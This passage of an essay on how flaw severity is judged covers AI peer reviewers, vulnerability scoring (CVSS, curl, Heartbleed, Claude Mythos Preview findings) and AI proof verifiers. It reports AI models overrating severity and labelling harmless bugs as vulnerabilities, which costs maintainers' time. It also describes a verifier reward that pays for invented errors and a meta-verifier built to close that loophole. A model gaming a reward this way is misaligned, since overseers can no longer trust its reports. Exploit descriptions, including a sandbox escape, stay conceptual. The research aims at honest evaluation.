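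Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues also asked whether each reviewer's scores differed between accepted and rejected papers, and their results on this question look much more like Jin's. Human reviews of rejected papers scored significantly higher for finding critical flaws than those of accepted papers, and the difference was nearly three times as large as for minor flaws. The only significant difference among the AI reviewers was that DeepReview's ordering was slightly better on accepted papers. The researchers describe the AI reviewers as applying "an essentially uniform standard" whatever the merit of the paper.

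This comparison favours the humans in two ways. Area chairs read the human reviews before deciding, so those reviews partly caused the decisions they appear to predict. The AI reviewers' scores for critical flaws also varied more from paper to paper, typically by nearly twice as much as the human scores, which makes a difference of the same size harder to detect. The human difference was only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an AI reviewer could have had a similar one that the test missed. The result is decent support for Jin's finding that AI reviewers respond too little to a paper's quality, but it doesn't show that they fail to respond at all.

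### Labelling a flaw and judging it

An AI system might be better at assessing a flaw when someone else has found it. In *CLAIMCHECK*, Ou, Walden and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and o1 on something close to this, using 168 weaknesses that human reviewers had identified in 41 rejected papers from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Experts had labelled each weakness's type, its subjectivity and how far they agreed with it. The experts did not rate severity, so the study bears on whether a complaint is well founded, and only indirectly on how much it matters.

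Given the paper and the human reviewer's complaint, the models were good at naming the kind of weakness. The best model, o1, matched the expert labels with an alpha (a measure of agreement much like kappa) of 0.95 on whether a complaint concerned novelty, and 0.71 on whether it concerned insufficient evidence. The models were much worse at predicting how far the expert agreed with the complaint, where the best alpha was 0.27. The experts had agreed with one another even less in a pilot, so a higher figure may not have been possible. Ou and colleagues suggest that labels such as novelty are easy because reviewers use telltale words. A model can recognize a complaint about novelty without knowing whether the work is new.

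The models also struggled when they had to find the weakness themselves. Ou and colleagues gave them claims that human reviewers had disputed and asked what was wrong with each one. GPT-4o, which compared the answers, judged that the models raised a different issue from the reviewer's more than 80% of the time. A different issue can still be real, but the researchers read the models' answers and found many of them overly generic. All the papers in the collection were rejected, so the study cannot show whether the models would have been as critical of good ones.

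### What people thought of AI reviews in practice

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a full-scale pilot of AI reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, and a survey of authors, reviewers and the senior people who oversee them. Respondents found the AI reviews useful on the whole, and preferred them to human reviews for technical accuracy and research suggestions. They also complained that the AI had difficulty ranking issues by significance, wrote reviews that were too long, and sometimes misread equations and tables.

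Authors have a motive to think that an AI reviewer makes too much of their paper's flaws, and a survey can't establish who is right about any particular flaw. But the same people who complained about priorities also rated the reviews highly for technical accuracy, so they were not simply hostile to AI criticism. The survey suggests that readers can trust much of what an AI reviewer reports as fact but still have to work out which parts matter.

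### Would newer models do better?

Most of the evidence comes from models that are no longer the best available. CriticGPT and GPT-4o date from 2024, and the AI reviewers in *PRISM* were published in 2024 and 2025. Jin's runs with Claude Opus are the most recent and ended in April 2026.

Jin's results give a hint of what a better model changes, because two of the reviewers ran on both GPT-4o and Claude Opus with the same prompts. With Claude Opus, the share of decisive concerns found rose from 26% to 68% for the single-prompt reviewer and from 37% to 65% for the AI Scientist reviewer. The false decisive rate rose from 25% to 49% for the single-prompt reviewer but fell from 55% to 36% for the AI Scientist reviewer. Claude Opus therefore found more flaws under both sets of prompts, but its effect on severity ratings depended on the prompts.

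I would therefore expect newer models to find more, and would not assume that they rate severity better until somebody has checked.

 

A fair check of newer models would need new papers. Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues chose recent conferences so that none of their AI reviewers could have been trained on the papers or the human reviews. Those reviews are now public, and a newer model trained on them might appear well calibrated because it had memorized which concerns the area chairs took seriously.

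## When is a software weakness a real security risk?

In software security, people can check severity ratings against evidence as well as each other's opinions. Organizations publish scores for tens of thousands of weaknesses a year, researchers track which ones attackers use, and anyone who doubts that a flaw is dangerous can try to exploit it.

### From a bug to harm

An attacker can exploit a bug only if they can make the faulty code run, so a mistake in a function that no program calls is not exploitable. The attacker also needs some control over the code's input. A calculation that goes wrong for one number in a billion is harmless if only the owner chooses the numbers. Other protections may still stop the attack. Web browsers, for example, handle pages inside a sandbox, a restricted process that limits what hostile code can touch. Finally, the attacker has to gain something, as they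 might by crashing a hospital's server but not by crashing their own copy of a program.

Bugs can also combine, so a judge who checks them one at a time may miss the danger. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which stretches of it have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported stretch was plausible but did not check the start. This omission was usually harmless. A second bug in the same code could crash the machine, but only if a single number was both below one limit and above a higher one, which looks impossible.

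The attack was possible because OpenBSD compared numbers by subtracting them. With an extreme enough starting value, the subtraction overflowed, so the result was too large for the space reserved for it and wrapped round to the wrong sign. OpenBSD didn't check the starting value, so an attacker could supply one that caused the overflow and crash any OpenBSD machine that answered connections over TCP, a basic Internet protocol. A reviewer who saw only the missing check could reasonably have called it minor.

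### What a severity score measures

The usual severity scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which runs from 0 to 10. Most published scores are base scores. In version 3.1, a scorer answers four questions about how hard the attack is and three about how much damage it does. Another question covers whether the damage spreads beyond the faulty component. If it does not, the formula is:

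exploitability = 8.22 × access × complexity × privileges × user interaction

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

base score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

Each answer has a fixed value. For example, an attack that works over a network gets a value of 0.85 for access, and one that requires access to the machine itself gets 0.55. High damage gets 0.56, low damage 0.22 and no damage 0. If there is no damage of any kind, the overall score is 0.

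The CVSS base score doesn't account for whether anyone has written a working attack, whether anyone is using it, or where the software runs. A flaw in an accounting program has the same base score on a laptop that never goes online and on a bank's public server. CVSS has other metrics for these factors, but whoever publishes the score usually can't know how each user has set up the software.

Two other sources focus on what attackers do. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone, anywhere in the world, will observe attempts to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. It does not estimate how bad a successful attack would be. CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities lists a flaw only if there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it and a clear way to deal with it.

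Only a small share of published vulnerabilities meets that standard. At the end of 2025, CISA's catalogue had nearly 1,500 entries, about half of one percent of the more than 300,000 in CVE, the public list of known vulnerabilities. The catalogue misses some exploitation, and FIRST, the association that runs EPSS, has cited research that puts the share at 2% to 7%. Even at 7%, most published vulnerabilities have no recorded attack. Some of them may still be dangerous, since defenders may have fixed them in time or failed to notice an attack.

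A judge assessing a new program gets little help from either source. Both cover flaws that already have a CVE number, and a bug that a critic has just found in new AI-written code doesn't have one. The judge could answer the CVSS questions, but that requires most of the knowledge the judge lacks.

### An overflow that scored 9.8 and then 3.3

curl is a program for transferring data over the Internet, with billions of installations in phones, cars and televisions. One of its options, "--retry-delay", sets how many seconds curl waits before it retries a failed transfer. Older versions multiplied this number by 1,000 to get milliseconds, and a large enough number overflowed. Stenberg (2023), in *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs*, gives the example of a user who asks for a delay of 18,446,744,073,709,552 seconds, or about 585 million years. On a 64-bit machine the multiplication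 wraps round to 384, so curl would retry after 384 milliseconds. (The post has 384 seconds, but a reader pointed out the slip in the comments.) On Windows, a delay of about 25 days was enough to cause the problem.

Jason Lee reported the overflow in July 2019. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, told him it was a bug but not a security problem, and released a fix that September. Four years later, Stenberg learned that an unknown person had obtained a CVE number for it. NIST's National Vulnerability Database had scored it 9.8, or "critical".

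Nobody disputed that the overflow in curl's retry delay was real. But the person who sets the delay is normally the one running curl, who has no reason to attack themselves. A stranger could choose the delay only if another program passed it to curl, and a stranger who wanted quick retries could ask for a delay of one second. The overflow would help them only if that program enforced a minimum delay but no maximum, and even then they could only cause some extra requests to a server.

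Stenberg asked MITRE, the non-profit organization that maintains the CVE list, to withdraw the entry. He reports in *Bogus CVE follow-ups* (2023) that MITRE refused because there was a "valid weakness" that could lead to a "valid security impact", namely a flood of retried requests. MITRE's reason was that the flaw exists and could cause harm, but it did not address how likely that harm is. The official description later did, and the version in OpenCVE's *CVE-2020-19909* entry calls the harm "not especially plausible" because the overflow happens only when a user wants curl to wait for weeks or longer.

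NIST changed its score on 5 September 2023. CVEfeed's *CVE-2020-19909* page preserves both sets of answers:

| Question | First answer | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attack come from? | Anywhere on a network | The machine itself |
| Does it need special conditions? | No | No |
| What privileges does the attacker need? | None | Low |
| Does another person have to do something? | No | No |
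| Damage to confidentiality (secrets leak) | High | None |
| Damage to integrity (data changes) | High | None |
| Damage to availability (service suffers) | High | Low |
| Exploitability + impact | 3.89 + 5.87 | 1.83 + 1.41 |
| Base score | 9.8 (critical) | 3.3 (low) |

NIST lowered the score by answering five of the seven questions differently. The formula was the same, and nobody had discovered anything new about the code. Correcting only the answers about damage would have lowered the score to 5.3, and correcting only those about access and privileges would have lowered it to 7.8. A scorer who knows that overflows can be catastrophic can easily make both mistakes by not asking what this one does. Stenberg wrote that the new score was less silly, but he still did not accept that there was any security problem.

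A score can also be too low. Heartbleed, which became public in April 2014, was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that much of the web used for encryption. A missing check on the length of a message let strangers read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time, and that memory could contain passwords or the server's private encryption key. The National Vulnerability Database scored Heartbleed 5.0, or "medium", under version 2 of CVSS.

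In version 2, damage to confidentiality could be none, partial or complete, and "complete" meant that an attacker could read everything on the system. Heartbleed revealed only scraps of memory, so "partial" was the right answer. But an attacker who finds the private key in one of those scraps can impersonate the website. Version 3 widened the top category to include small leaks with serious consequences, and Heartbleed scores 7.5, or "high", under the new rules. NIST had scored curl incorrectly, but it scored Heartbleed according to rules that were themselves flawed.

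### Claude's ratings and the reviewers'

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported encouraging results for AI severity ratings. Professional reviewers checked 198 of an AI model's vulnerability reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases, and to within one level in 98%. By 2 November, the comparison on Anthropic's vulnerability dashboard (2026) covered 1,868 findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models, and the agreement rates were almost the same (88.0% and 97.9%). The reviewers worked for outside security firms hired by Anthropic.

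| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

The agreement is much better than chance, with a kappa score of 0.78 in the table, compared with 0.33 between Gemini and senior researchers on flaws in papers. The 0.78 may be somewhat inflated if reviewers saw Claude's rating before giving their own. Claude's ratings were least reliable at the top of the scale, where the firms agreed with only 170 of its 302 "critical" ratings (56%). When Claude and a firm disagreed, Claude's rating was higher three times out of four.

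A more serious problem is how findings got into the table. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (May 2026) reports that reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as high or critical, so 493 were real but less severe than the model had rated them. The November table contains only 57 such findings. Unless the firms later raised hundreds of their ratings, most of the findings they had downgraded by May are missing from it.

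The likely reason is that the table covers only findings that Anthropic has reported to a software project or plans to report, and Anthropic prioritises serious ones. In the table, the firms rated 96% of Claude's high or critical findings as high or critical, compared with 62% in May. The lower figure is the better guide for a judge who has just received a finding, because nobody has yet filtered out the exaggerated ones. Even 62% may be too high. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) cites a warning from Echo, a software supply company, that the findings sent for review were probably not a random sample.

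The people who maintain the software tend to give lower ratings still. Echo compared Mythos Preview's ratings of 27 vulnerabilities with CVE numbers to those of maintainers and independent scorers. The model had overrated 13 and underrated one, and only one of its eight "critical" ratings held up. A later analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), found that Claude had rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while the maintainers of the same software put only 51.3% at those levels. Garrity doesn't give the number of findings, and his employer, VulnCheck, sells help with deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first. The security firm XBOW also found that the model tends to overstate the practical relevance of its findings, SecurityWeek reports.

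In two cases from Help Net Security's article, the model failed to account for the access an attacker would need and the limits on what they could do. It rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates long-running tasks, as critical because an attacker could control another user's tasks. Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3, since the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential and could only affect tasks they knew about. The model also rated a flaw in MinIO, a storage program, as critical. An outside firm lowered that rating to high, and the maintainers lowered it to medium. An attacker needed a secret key to exploit the flaw and could then only read data.

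Anthropic's explanation is similar. Maintainers often have severity rules for their project that Claude doesn't see when it rates a finding, and the outside firms take more of that context into account. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree about severity. Maintainers have reasons to play a flaw down, because a severe rating is embarrassing and creates urgent work. But other people can check that the Temporal flaw requires a privileged credential, so at least that downgrade doesn't depend on trusting the maintainers.

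### Bugs that are not vulnerabilities

Before anyone rates a vulnerability, someone has to decide that the bug is a vulnerability. Anthropic's dashboard gives a true positive rate of 94.2% for the findings that outside firms reviewed. The true positives include findings that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the code isn't normally reachable or the project never promised to protect against that kind of attack. The rate therefore mostly measures whether the flaws exist, and the models do very well on that measure.

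Carlini and colleagues write that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced 112 bug reports about Firefox, all true positives. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), Mozilla, which makes Firefox, confirmed 22 of the 112 as security-sensitive and rated 14 as high severity. A judge who assumed that every confirmed bug was a vulnerability would therefore have been wrong about four times out of five. Still, the 14 high-severity bugs were equal in number to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in all of 2025.

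Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. In *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026), SecurityWeek noted that Mozilla's advisory credited Claude with only three CVE numbers, and inferred that many of the other vulnerabilities were probably minor. The low count is weak evidence of this, because Mozilla often groups many memory bugs handled by its own team under a single CVE number.

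In May 2026, Stenberg received a Mythos Preview report of five "confirmed security vulnerabilities" in curl. After several hours' work, the curl security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and classed another as "just a bug" (Stenberg, *curl up 2026 summary*, 2026). The other three were false positives because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions.

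In November, an automated Anthropic service sent curl another 45 claimed vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as bugs but not vulnerabilities. Three were not bugs. The last was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

The service rated 44 of the 45 findings low and one medium, and the confirmed ones were indeed low, so these reports did not exaggerate severity as the "critical" ratings had. The service's mistake was to count the other 40 as vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to use the word "vulnerability". The counts differ partly because the curl project had recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability and now dismisses more of the far-fetched ones. The line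 between a bug and a vulnerability isn't always clear to experts either. In an April 2026 message to curl's mailing list, Stenberg mentions confirming a vulnerability and then deciding that it was just a bug.

Sorting these reports takes scarce expert time. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) points out that a plausible but wrong report is easy to produce and slow to deal with. The same is true of a correct report of a harmless bug, which a maintainer can't dismiss by showing that the bug doesn't exist. By May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, and Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them.

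Ignoring the reports would be risky, though. In May 2026, Stenberg wrote that every curl vulnerability of the last few years had been low or medium severity. Later that year, someone reported a flaw that the project rated high, its first since 2023. Stenberg announced that curl would bring forward a release to fix it, along with 21 less serious vulnerabilities. Stenberg explains that since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low and medium flaws in public and keep only high and critical ones private. This should let more people help with the minor reports, but whoever finds a flaw now has to make the first judgment of how serious it is.

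### What a working exploit proves

The most convincing way to show that an attacker could use a weakness is to exploit it safely on a test machine. A working exploit shows that an attacker's input can reach the faulty code and have the claimed effect. A judge doesn't need to understand how the exploit works to see, for example, that it exposed a protected file.

Carlini and colleagues found that AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects when a program touches memory it shouldn't, separates real memory bugs from imaginary ones perfectly. But most memory bugs don't let an attacker take control. When Mythos Preview tried to crash a large collection of open-source programs from about 7,000 starting points, it produced 595 crashes in the two mildest of five categories and took complete control of the program's execution in only ten cases. It also found a 16-year-old bug in the video library FFmpeg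 that can crash the program by writing a few bytes in the wrong place, but Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to do anything worse with it.

Even an exploit that takes full control shows only what is possible under the conditions of the test. In one of Anthropic's benchmarks, models had to turn known crashes in the part of Firefox that runs web pages' JavaScript code into working exploits. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 trials. But as Help Net Security points out, the test left out the browser's sandbox and other defences, so an attacker with one of these exploits would still need a way past them. Carlini and colleagues report that in a separate case the model did escape a browser's sandboxes, by combining four vulnerabilities. Test conditions could also mislead a judge about the Temporal flaw. A tester who gave themselves the privileged credential could demonstrate the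 attack every time, and the judge might not realize that almost no real attacker would have that credential.

A judge learns much less from a failed attempt, because the tester may just not have been good enough. Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts to exploit the same set of Firefox flaws. Those failures didn't mean the flaws were harmless, as Anthropic's next model showed within weeks.

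When a tester fails to exploit a flaw, how much that should reassure the judge depends on how often the tester succeeds with exploitable flaws. Suppose half of all flaws of some kind are exploitable. If the tester can exploit 72% of those, a failure lowers the probability that a flaw is exploitable from 50% to about 22%. If the tester can exploit only 1% of them, a failure lowers it only to just below 50%. A judge usually doesn't know this success rate, and a real attacker may have better tools, more time, or a second bug to combine with the first.

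Carlini and colleagues faced this problem with a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that cloud providers use to keep customers' systems apart on shared hardware. The flaw let a hostile customer write to the host machine's memory. Mythos Preview could not use it to do more than cause a crash, but the researchers still treated it as a vulnerability, partly because an attacker might be able to use it as one step in a longer attack.

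## When is a gap in a proof fatal?

A mathematician finds out how serious a gap in a proof is by trying to fill it, much as a tester finds out how serious a software weakness is by trying to exploit it. The harder the gap is to fill, the more serious it is.

### From a skipped line to a false theorem

Suppose a proof states that n² + n is even for every whole number n, because it equals n × (n + 1). The proof leaves out the fact that one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. Readers fill in routine steps like this without noticing, and a proof that spelled them all out would be very hard to read.

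A popular version of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes has a worse problem. It multiplies together the primes on any list, adds 1, and concludes that the result is a new prime. The result isn't always prime. For example, 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which equals 59 × 509. Anyone with a calculator can confirm the error, and it seems fatal, but one sentence repairs the proof. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so its prime factors are not on the list.

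Other gaps need a new idea. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. In 1890 Percy Heawood produced a map on which Kempe's method fails. Heawood could save only a weaker theorem, that five colours are enough. The four-colour theorem had no accepted proof until 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check a very long list of cases.

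A gap is fatal if the theorem itself is false. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, and somebody might think they had proved that it is always prime. But when n is 40 it equals 41 × 41, so no repair could make the proof work.

Heawood's map and the number 30,031 each show that a step in a proof is wrong, but not how much the error matters. The error exposed by 30,031 took one sentence to repair, while the one exposed by Heawood's map took 86 years. A written repair shows that a gap can be repaired, and a counterexample to the theorem shows that the theorem is false. Showing that a gap needs a new idea is much harder, because a failed repair, like a failed exploit, may only mean that the person who tried wasn't good enough.

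### Wiles and Mochizuki

In June 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Nick Katz, a colleague at Princeton, was one of the referees. He checked his part of the manuscript line by line and emailed Wiles questions whenever he didn't understand something. Wiles could answer most of them quickly, but in August Katz asked one that Wiles couldn't answer. The proof needed an upper limit on the size of an algebraic object called a Selmer group, and the argument for that limit was incomplete.

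In a public message that December, Wiles wrote that he had correctly reduced most of the work to this calculation, that the calculation was not finished, and that he expected to finish it soon using the ideas he already had. He was wrong about that last point. In September 1994, after months of work with his former student Richard Taylor, he realized that an approach he had abandoned years earlier would work where the newer one had failed. The corrected proof appeared in 1995.

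Everyone involved, including the author, agreed that the gap existed, but nobody knew how serious it was, and the person who understood the proof best underestimated it. The gap was fatal to the 1993 proof by the definition used here, because filling it took a different idea, even though the theorem was true and much of the argument survived. Nobody could be sure that the theorem was true until the proof had been repaired.

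The dispute over Shinichi Mochizuki's work is different. In 2012 Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University, posted four long papers that he said proved the abc conjecture. For whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy a + b = c, the conjecture limits how often c can be much larger than the product of the different primes that divide a, b and c. (In 1 + 8 = 9, those primes are 2 and 3, so c is 9 and the product is 6.) The proof depends on Corollary 3.12, an inequality in the third paper.

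The number theorists Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days discussing the proof with Mochizuki in Kyoto in 2018. They concluded that the proof of Corollary 3.12 has a gap that small changes cannot repair. Mochizuki's argument compares several copies of the same mathematical objects, and Scholze and Stix argued that if one keeps consistent track of how the copies correspond, the inequality no longer gives anything useful. Mochizuki replied that there is no gap and that they had simplified away distinctions the proof relies on. His own institute's journal published the papers in 2021, but many number theorists still do not accept the proof.

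Only Wiles's gap was a confirmed flaw whose importance was uncertain. In Mochizuki's case, experts disagree about whether there is a flaw, but it is clearer how much one would matter, because the claimed proof of the abc conjecture depends on Corollary 3.12. The case also shows that a judge can't always confirm a flaw that a critic has pointed to. Scholze and Stix identified the exact place where they think the proof fails, but a non-expert who looks there still can't tell who is right.

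### Errors and gaps in AI checking

AI systems now write proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and their developers use other models, called verifiers, to check the proofs. A verifier lists the problems in a proof and usually gives the proof a verdict or score, so it is both critic and judge.

In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) built a system that solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. A model writes a solution and tries to improve it, a verifier reports the flaws, and the model revises its work. The verifier must classify each flaw as a critical error or a justification gap. A critical error is a false statement or a logical fallacy that breaks the chain of reasoning, and the verifier skips any later step that depends on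 it. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a complete argument. The verifier assumes that the step is true and continues, so it can still find flaws in later steps.

These categories describe how a step fails, not how hard it is to fix. The false claim in the popular version of Euclid's proof would probably count as a critical error, while Wiles's unfinished calculation would count as a justification gap. Huang and Yang recognize that a major gap can invalidate a proof if nobody can repair it, and that a minor gap may just be a concise argument.

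The verifier's instructions forbid it from correcting errors or filling gaps, so it never tests how hard a repair would be. The rest of the system tests this by revising the solution repeatedly. It rejects a solution that still has critical errors or major gaps after these revisions, and accepts one only if it passes the verifier five times. Huang and Yang observed, without measuring how often, that the verifier seldom missed critical errors. The problems it reported as critical were not always so, but they almost always needed some revision. Some of the gaps it reported were only slightly beyond trivial.

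For *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts with PhD-level training read 888 AI-written proofs of university-level problems. They labelled the first fatal error in each invalid proof, meaning one that invalidates the overall argument. They also labelled recoverable errors, which need only a small correction or an additional justification. Earlier collections often recorded just the first error of any kind. Kong and colleagues found this unsuitable because AI-written proofs often contain a minor slip before the fatal error. A grader who stops at the slip might reject the proof for a misprint and never reach the step that makes it invalid.

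The researchers then asked models to judge the same proofs. The table shows the results for four models. The last column counts a rejection only if another model found that the judging model's explanation agreed with the experts' analysis.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
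| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it judged severity too strictly. It often treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a substantive error. It also accepted 112 invalid proofs, mostly because it missed reasoning errors. Claude Opus 4.8 rarely rejected a valid proof, but it accepted most of the invalid ones. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the exact rates may be out of date.

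### A checker for the checker

As the last two columns of the table show, a verifier can reach the right verdict from a wrong complaint, and training can encourage this. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent it in *DeepSeekMath-V2* by training a second verifier to review the first.

They started with 17,503 contest problems that require proofs. A model wrote candidate proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or critical gap got 0. The researchers then trained a verifier to list the issues in each proof and predict the experts' score. As long as its answer was in the right format, its reward was:

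reward = 1 − |predicted score − experts' score|

This formula does not use the list of issues. If the experts and the verifier both gave a proof 0, the verifier received the full reward even if the error it reported did not exist.

To close this loophole, mathematicians scored a set of the verifier's analyses, again with 0, 0.5 or 1. They considered whether the reported issues existed and whether those issues justified the score. Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings, and then trained the verifier again with a new reward:

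reward = (1 − |predicted score − experts' score|) × meta-verifier's rating of the analysis

A correct score based on an invented error now receives no reward if the meta-verifier detects that the error was invented. An analysis that gives 0.5 to a proof the experts scored 0 receives at most half the reward, even if it is well argued.

On proofs held back from training, the meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's accuracy in predicting the experts' scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier therefore seems to have improved the verifier's reasons without making it better at telling fatal problems from minor ones. Even the improvement in reasons is somewhat uncertain, because the verifier had just been trained to score well with the meta-verifier. The rating also combines whether the issues exist with how much they matter, so we can't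 tell which of the two judgments improved.

Kong and colleagues got a slightly more encouraging result from a similar idea. Their verifier rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs when they rewarded it for sound reasons as well as correct verdicts, compared with 67.3% when they rewarded verdicts alone. It accepted about as many valid proofs either way. Their second checker could compare each analysis with an expert's analysis of the same proof, which may have made its feedback more useful. But the test used only 94 proofs, so the difference amounts to only a few proofs.

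Shao and colleagues also used the two checkers to label new proofs automatically. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier votes on every analysis that reports a problem. If the vote upholds enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no analysis reports a legitimate problem, the proof gets 1. Any other proof is sent to a human expert or discarded. These labels entirely replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks.

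Repeated checks can catch errors that a verifier notices only some of the time, but not errors it always misses. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia system with a similar design that entered the 2026 IMO. Its verifiers judged each proof 16 times, and the system accepted a proof only if every judgment gave full marks. The official graders gave the system 30 points out of 42, just above the gold-medal threshold of 29.

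The system's own verifiers and a separate panel of models that graded the proofs afterwards both estimated about 32 points. The whole difference from the official score came from Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a shared blind spot in model-based checking. The two-point error is small overall, but all of it fell on the two proofs that did not work, where a judge would most need a second opinion.

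### Rejecting every doubtful step

A verifier can avoid rating severity by treating every unresolved problem as serious. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) takes roughly this approach to test whether AI systems can prove 398 results from recent papers in theoretical computer science. While a system searches for a proof, its verifier must reject any attempt in which it noticed "ANY gap, caveat, or 'minor' concern in a load-bearing step", meaning a step that the conclusion depends on.

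The rule is meant for a verifier that finds a real gap and then argues that it is minor. The verifier also doesn't have to guess whether somebody could fill the gap, because the author has to fill it. With each rejection, the verifier must identify the faulty step, explain the error and state the repair needed, and the model that wrote the proof can try again.

The verifier still has to make some judgment of significance when deciding which steps the proof depends on. Under this rule, the verifier also sends back proofs whose gaps any specialist could fill in a minute. If the author is an AI system, this mostly uses extra computing time, although the system will run out of attempts on some good proofs. If journals applied the same rule to human authors, they would send back a large share of the papers they now publish.

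The final score comes from three separate verifiers, all copies of GPT-5.5, which read the finished proof with instructions to treat any uncertain step as not established. At least two have to pass it. One of the researchers checked ten accepted proofs and found all ten correct, which is reassuring but still compatible with an error rate of up to about a quarter. The check covered only accepted proofs, so it can't show how many correct proofs the verifiers rejected.

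Kong and colleagues measured the effect of a related kind of strictness. When their verifier checked each proof once, it accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and 23% of invalid ones. When it had to approve a proof in all of eight checks, it accepted 79.4% of valid proofs and 15% of invalid ones. The benefit depends on how many of the proofs are valid to begin with. If one in ten is valid, the stricter rule raises the share of accepted proofs that are valid from 28% to 37%. If half are valid, the share rises from 78% to 84%. In both cases the stricter rule rejects two more of every hundred valid proofs, which seems worthwhile.

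But those figures come from running the same verifier more times, not from telling it to treat minor concerns as serious. The second kind of strictness could lead it to reject many more valid proofs, as GPT-5.5's rejections suggest.

### Measuring the repair

Huang and colleagues, whose paper is mainly about detecting AI-written mathematics, ask their grader to rate severity directly. They assume every published proof has defects, so the grader rates each proof by how much work it would take to correct it.

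The grader first goes through the proof line by line and lists every defect, however trivial. It must quote the relevant words exactly for each one, and it may not count something as missing if the rest of the paper probably supplies it. It then picks the worst defect and ignores the others, because a proof with three cosmetic slips is still sound. Finally, it tries to repair that defect and chooses one of four levels, each of which requires specific evidence. It also gives a severity score from 0 to 10. The last column of the table shows the scores whose descriptions best match each level.

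| Level | What the grader must provide | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| No repair needed | A list of defects that contains only cosmetic or notational ones | 0–2 |
| One line | The missing step or assumption, written out | 3–4 |
| Nontrivial | The new argument that the proof needs, and the reason a short repair fails | 5–8 |
| Unfixable | A counterexample to the theorem itself | 9–10 |

The grader cannot call a proof unfixable just because one step is false, since an author can replace the step. The number 30,031 would not count against Euclid's theorem, and the grader would have to write out the sentence that saves the proof. This rule clearly improves on the category of "critical error". A judge who knows some mathematics may also be able to check a written repair or a counterexample without being able to find one. The "nontrivial" level is harder to check, because the grader may claim that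 no short repair works when it has only failed to find one.

Huang and colleagues tested the grader on proofs from papers that their authors had withdrawn from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. Reviewers had pointed out a flaw in 17 of the proofs and described another 13 as correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, following the grading instructions, gave the flawed proofs an average severity of 7.08 and the others 4.23. The probability that a randomly chosen flawed proof scored higher than a randomly chosen one of the 13 others was 0.81, where 0.5 would be chance.

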